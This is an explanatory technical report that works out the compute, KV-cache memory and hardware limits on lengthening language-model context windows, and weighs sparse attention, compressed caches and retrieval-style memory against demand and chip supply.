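With dense attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one. Reading *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, so an input 30 times longer needs about 900 times as many. The rest of the computation, passing each token through the model's parameters, grows only 30-fold.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives formulas for both parts. The number of operations per token is

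parameters: 2 × active parameters

attention: 2 × (*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) × context length × heads × layers

Attention uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key of length *d*ₖ, used to judge the token's relevance, and a value of length *d*ᵥ, which carries its content. Each layer runs copies of the attention operation, called heads, in parallel.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, each with 128 attention heads whose keys and values are 128 numbers long. To process one token, it therefore performs 810 billion operations with its parameters, plus 8.3 million in attention for every token of context. Attention takes as many operations as the parameters do at about 98,000 tokens of context. At a million, well beyond the model's actual window of 128,000, attention would take ten times as many operations as everything else. Reading 30 million tokens would take about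 760 times as much computation as reading one million.

Memory grows more slowly but starts high. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In Llama 3.1 405B, groups of heads share keys and values, which leaves eight sets per layer. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token needs

2 (key and value) × 126 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

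The cache takes up about 0.5 TB for a million tokens and 500 TB for a billion. Willison (2024) quotes an estimate from the AI company Magic that supports this calculation. Magic estimated that storing the cache for 100 million tokens would take 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips per user. At 80 GB each, those chips hold 51 TB, and the formula gives 51.6 TB.

Current server racks hold much less than 500 TB. Epoch AI lists 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips, for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack and 20.7 TB for the newer GB300 rack. For a single user, Llama's cache for a billion tokens would fill 25 of the newer racks. At the 780 million tokens that Epoch AI's trend implies for December 2026, it would fill about 20.

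Speed is another problem, because the chips must read the whole cache for each token they generate. A GB300 rack can read its entire memory in 36 milliseconds, so a user whose cache filled the rack would get at most 28 tokens per second, below the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the minimum for acceptable service. Epoch AI also found that real systems achieve only about 30% of the stated memory speed, which would reduce the rate to about eight tokens per second. Generating several tokens per pass would recover some of the lost speed.

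#### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens per second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It estimated 20 billion with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000, so output fell 40-fold when inputs became 16 times longer.

Inference capacity is growing quickly, but not nearly fast enough for context windows to grow 30x per year. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had risen 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing capacity. If the number of requests stayed the same, the whole 4.6x went into longer inputs, and output kept falling with length as it did for Kimi K2.6, inputs could become about three times longer each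 year. Growth of 30x would need about 90 times more capacity each year, rising towards 900 times as attention came to account for most of the computation.

The number of requests is also growing. Epoch AI found that rough indicators of demand for tokens were growing by about 10x per year, while supply at a fixed input length grew by 3.4x. Longer windows need the same chips that serve this demand, so most of any rapid growth in window length would have to come from more efficient ways of handling context.

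### Smaller caches and sparse attention

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of such savings. Its *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through the model:

- **Compressed sparse attention** merges the cache entries of each short run of tokens into one. A small scoring network, the indexer, then rates the merged entries for each new token, and the model attends only to the highest-rated ones.
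- **Heavily compressed attention** merges much longer runs. So few entries remain that the model can attend to all of them.

Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby text usually matters most. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per generated token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek estimates that the V4 cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a common design with eight sets of keys and values, as in Llama 3.1 405B.

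According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's next model shrinks the cache further by sharing one cache across several layers and storing most of it at four bits per number. The part of the cache that grows with the input takes 890 bytes per token, 580 times less than in Llama 3.1 405B. Generating a token takes only a quarter more compute with a million tokens of context than with 4,000.

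| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 1 million tokens | Cache for 1 billion tokens | Tokens that would fill a GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 516 GB | 516 TB | 40 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 KB | 35 GB | 35 TB | 590 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB | 3.6 TB | 5.8 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB | 0.89 TB | 23 billion |

The last column assumes that all the memory is used for context, with none left for the model itself, and none of these models accepts more than about a million tokens. Even so, the table shows that a single rack could now store a billion tokens of context for one user, which removes one objection to very long windows.

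Computation is harder to eliminate. DeepSeek's indexer takes little compute, but for each token it still searches a list that grows with the input, so the total work of selecting entries grows with the square of the input's length. V4.1-Flash reduces this work by having later layers search only the candidates that an earlier layer picked.

The startup Subquadratic reports having removed the squared term. According to its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the compute needed to select tokens and to attend to them grows in proportion to input length. The company puts the saving per attention layer, compared with dense attention, at 23x for 128,000 tokens and 575x for Savant's full window of 4 million. The saving therefore grows 25-fold while the input grows about 31-fold, roughly as expected if compute were proportional to length.

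Subquadratic's timings also fit a processing time that grows roughly in proportion to input length. Savant produces its first token after 10.28 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with 4 million. At that rate, a billion tokens would take about three hours to read, so very long inputs would be slow even with proportional growth, unless the service had already processed and stored most of the text.

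Savant scored 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of tests that mostly involve finding and combining planted information. The company reported this result itself and lists no other model's score at that length. The score is good evidence that Savant can find information in 4 million tokens, but weaker evidence that it can reason over them.

#### How 0GM-2.0 uses its memory

0GM-2.0's 120 million tokens of memory depend on a different method. Riley (2026) reports in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* that the model builds on Memory Sparse Attention. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed that method in *MSA*, using a model with 4 billion parameters.

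Chen and colleagues' system first processes each document separately, dividing it into chunks of 64 tokens and averaging the keys and values within each chunk. To answer a question, the system compares it with all the chunks, scores each document by its best-matching chunk and selects the top 16 documents. Only their averaged keys and values enter the model's attention. Position numbers restart at zero in each document, so a model trained on 64,000 tokens can process a far larger collection without using position numbers it wasn't trained on.

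The averaged cache for 100 million tokens takes up about 169 GB. Two graphics chips hold the roughly 56 GB needed for the search, and the rest stays in the server's ordinary memory until the system selects it. Chen and colleagues report that answer quality on one question-answering dataset fell by less than 9% as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens.

Much of that quality depends on the system loading the full text of the documents it chooses into the model's input. Without this step, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5. The averaged cache is often too coarse to answer questions from, though it is good enough to find the right documents.

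This design doesn't meet the test for a context window because the model doesn't take in the whole memory for a single query. It searches the whole memory but reads only a small part of it, and because it processes each document separately, it can't connect two documents until it has selected both. DeepSeek's models also attend to only a selection, but they process the input as one sequence and select again for each token. If 0GM-2.0 keeps the original design in these respects, its 120 million tokens are closer to a searchable archive than a context window and don't belong in Epoch AI's trend.

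0G Labs, the developer, reports that its model beat GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 on seven of ten memory benchmarks in internal tests. The rival models used a shared retrieval system. Four of the benchmarks that Riley names also appear in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the largest collection had 10 million tokens. The scores may therefore reflect a good retrieval method without showing that it works at 120 million tokens.

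### Training on long inputs

A model also has to learn to use a long window, and learning this may weaken its other abilities. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the length of the training window. Scores on language understanding and general knowledge peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. The models predicted ordinary text best at about 8,192 tokens.

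Their explanation is that a model can predict the next token either from knowledge stored in its parameters or from the text in front of it. When long inputs contain the answer, training puts less pressure on the model to store it. They also prove that the minimum a model must store to reach a given accuracy never rises as the window gets longer. A second experiment, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, kept the input length fixed and varied how many of the documents were relevant. Training with more relevant documents improved answers when the test included helpful text and worsened them when the text was misleading or absent.

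These results show a trade-off rather than a ceiling on context windows. The pretraining tests used short questions with no supporting text, so they measured what the models had stored, not how well they handled long inputs. The models were also tiny; DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has more than 700 times as many parameters as the largest of them. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens, 32 times the length that worked best for general knowledge in the small models, before extending it to a million. It still outperformed its predecessor, though nobody has shown whether a shorter training window would have given it more knowledge.

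### How much context people use

Most requests are far below the context limit. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which the average input has about 6,000 tokens. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000, though a long coding session can reach several hundred thousand.

OpenAI also sets its default context length below the maximum. According to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI raised GPT-6.1 Sol's default from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens on 12 October in its coding tool Codex and its Work product. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called the new setting the best balance for the great majority of users. Users can still choose the model's maximum of one million tokens.

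OpenAI raised the default so that its tools would compress context less often. When a session nears the limit, the system replaces older material with a summary and continues. This lets a session run indefinitely within a modest window and makes each later request cheaper.

Each summary also loses detail, and the next one summarizes what is left. The AI researcher Chen Zhang estimates that an agent with a 128,000-token window must compress its context every half hour, or eight times in a four-hour session, while a million tokens might last the whole session. At the same rate, OpenAI's old default would last about one hour, the new one two hours, and a 10-million-token window a full working week. Zhang concludes that these losses are a reason to make windows longer. The argument is strongest for long projects where an early detail matters later, and it matters little for a typical 6,000-token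 request.

### Prospects for longer windows

Several changes make further growth easier than it was in 2024. A GB300 rack has about 32 times as much fast memory as an eight-chip H100 server, which has 640 GB, and caches have shrunk even faster than memory has grown. Developers also have a reason to use the extra room, because they are training agents on longer tasks. Judging by prices, long inputs seem to be getting easier to serve. In August 2025, Anthropic charged twice as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4 when a request exceeded 200,000 tokens. By March 2026, Willison noted, Anthropic had dropped the surcharge for its newer models, although Google and OpenAI still had one. Sottiaux has said that OpenAI will keep raising the limit.

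But developers can use the same savings to serve more people. DeepSeek cut the cache to a quarter of its size between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash but kept the window at a million tokens, and said it aimed to serve agents more cheaply. Fast memory is also scarce. Epoch AI found that HBM and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations already use so much HBM that services move part of the cache to slower memory and disks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists the capacity and speed of that storage among the main obstacles to lower costs.

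Windows of several million tokens are already technically possible, as Savant and Fern 0.1 show, and the leading companies could probably offer them if enough customers would pay. A return to 30x per year is much less likely. Leading models would have to go from one million tokens to 900 million in two years. Growth in capacity alone would support only about a tenfold increase in that time, even if the number of requests stayed the same. Better designs would have to provide the remaining factor of 90, and developers would have to use those gains for longer windows instead of lower prices.
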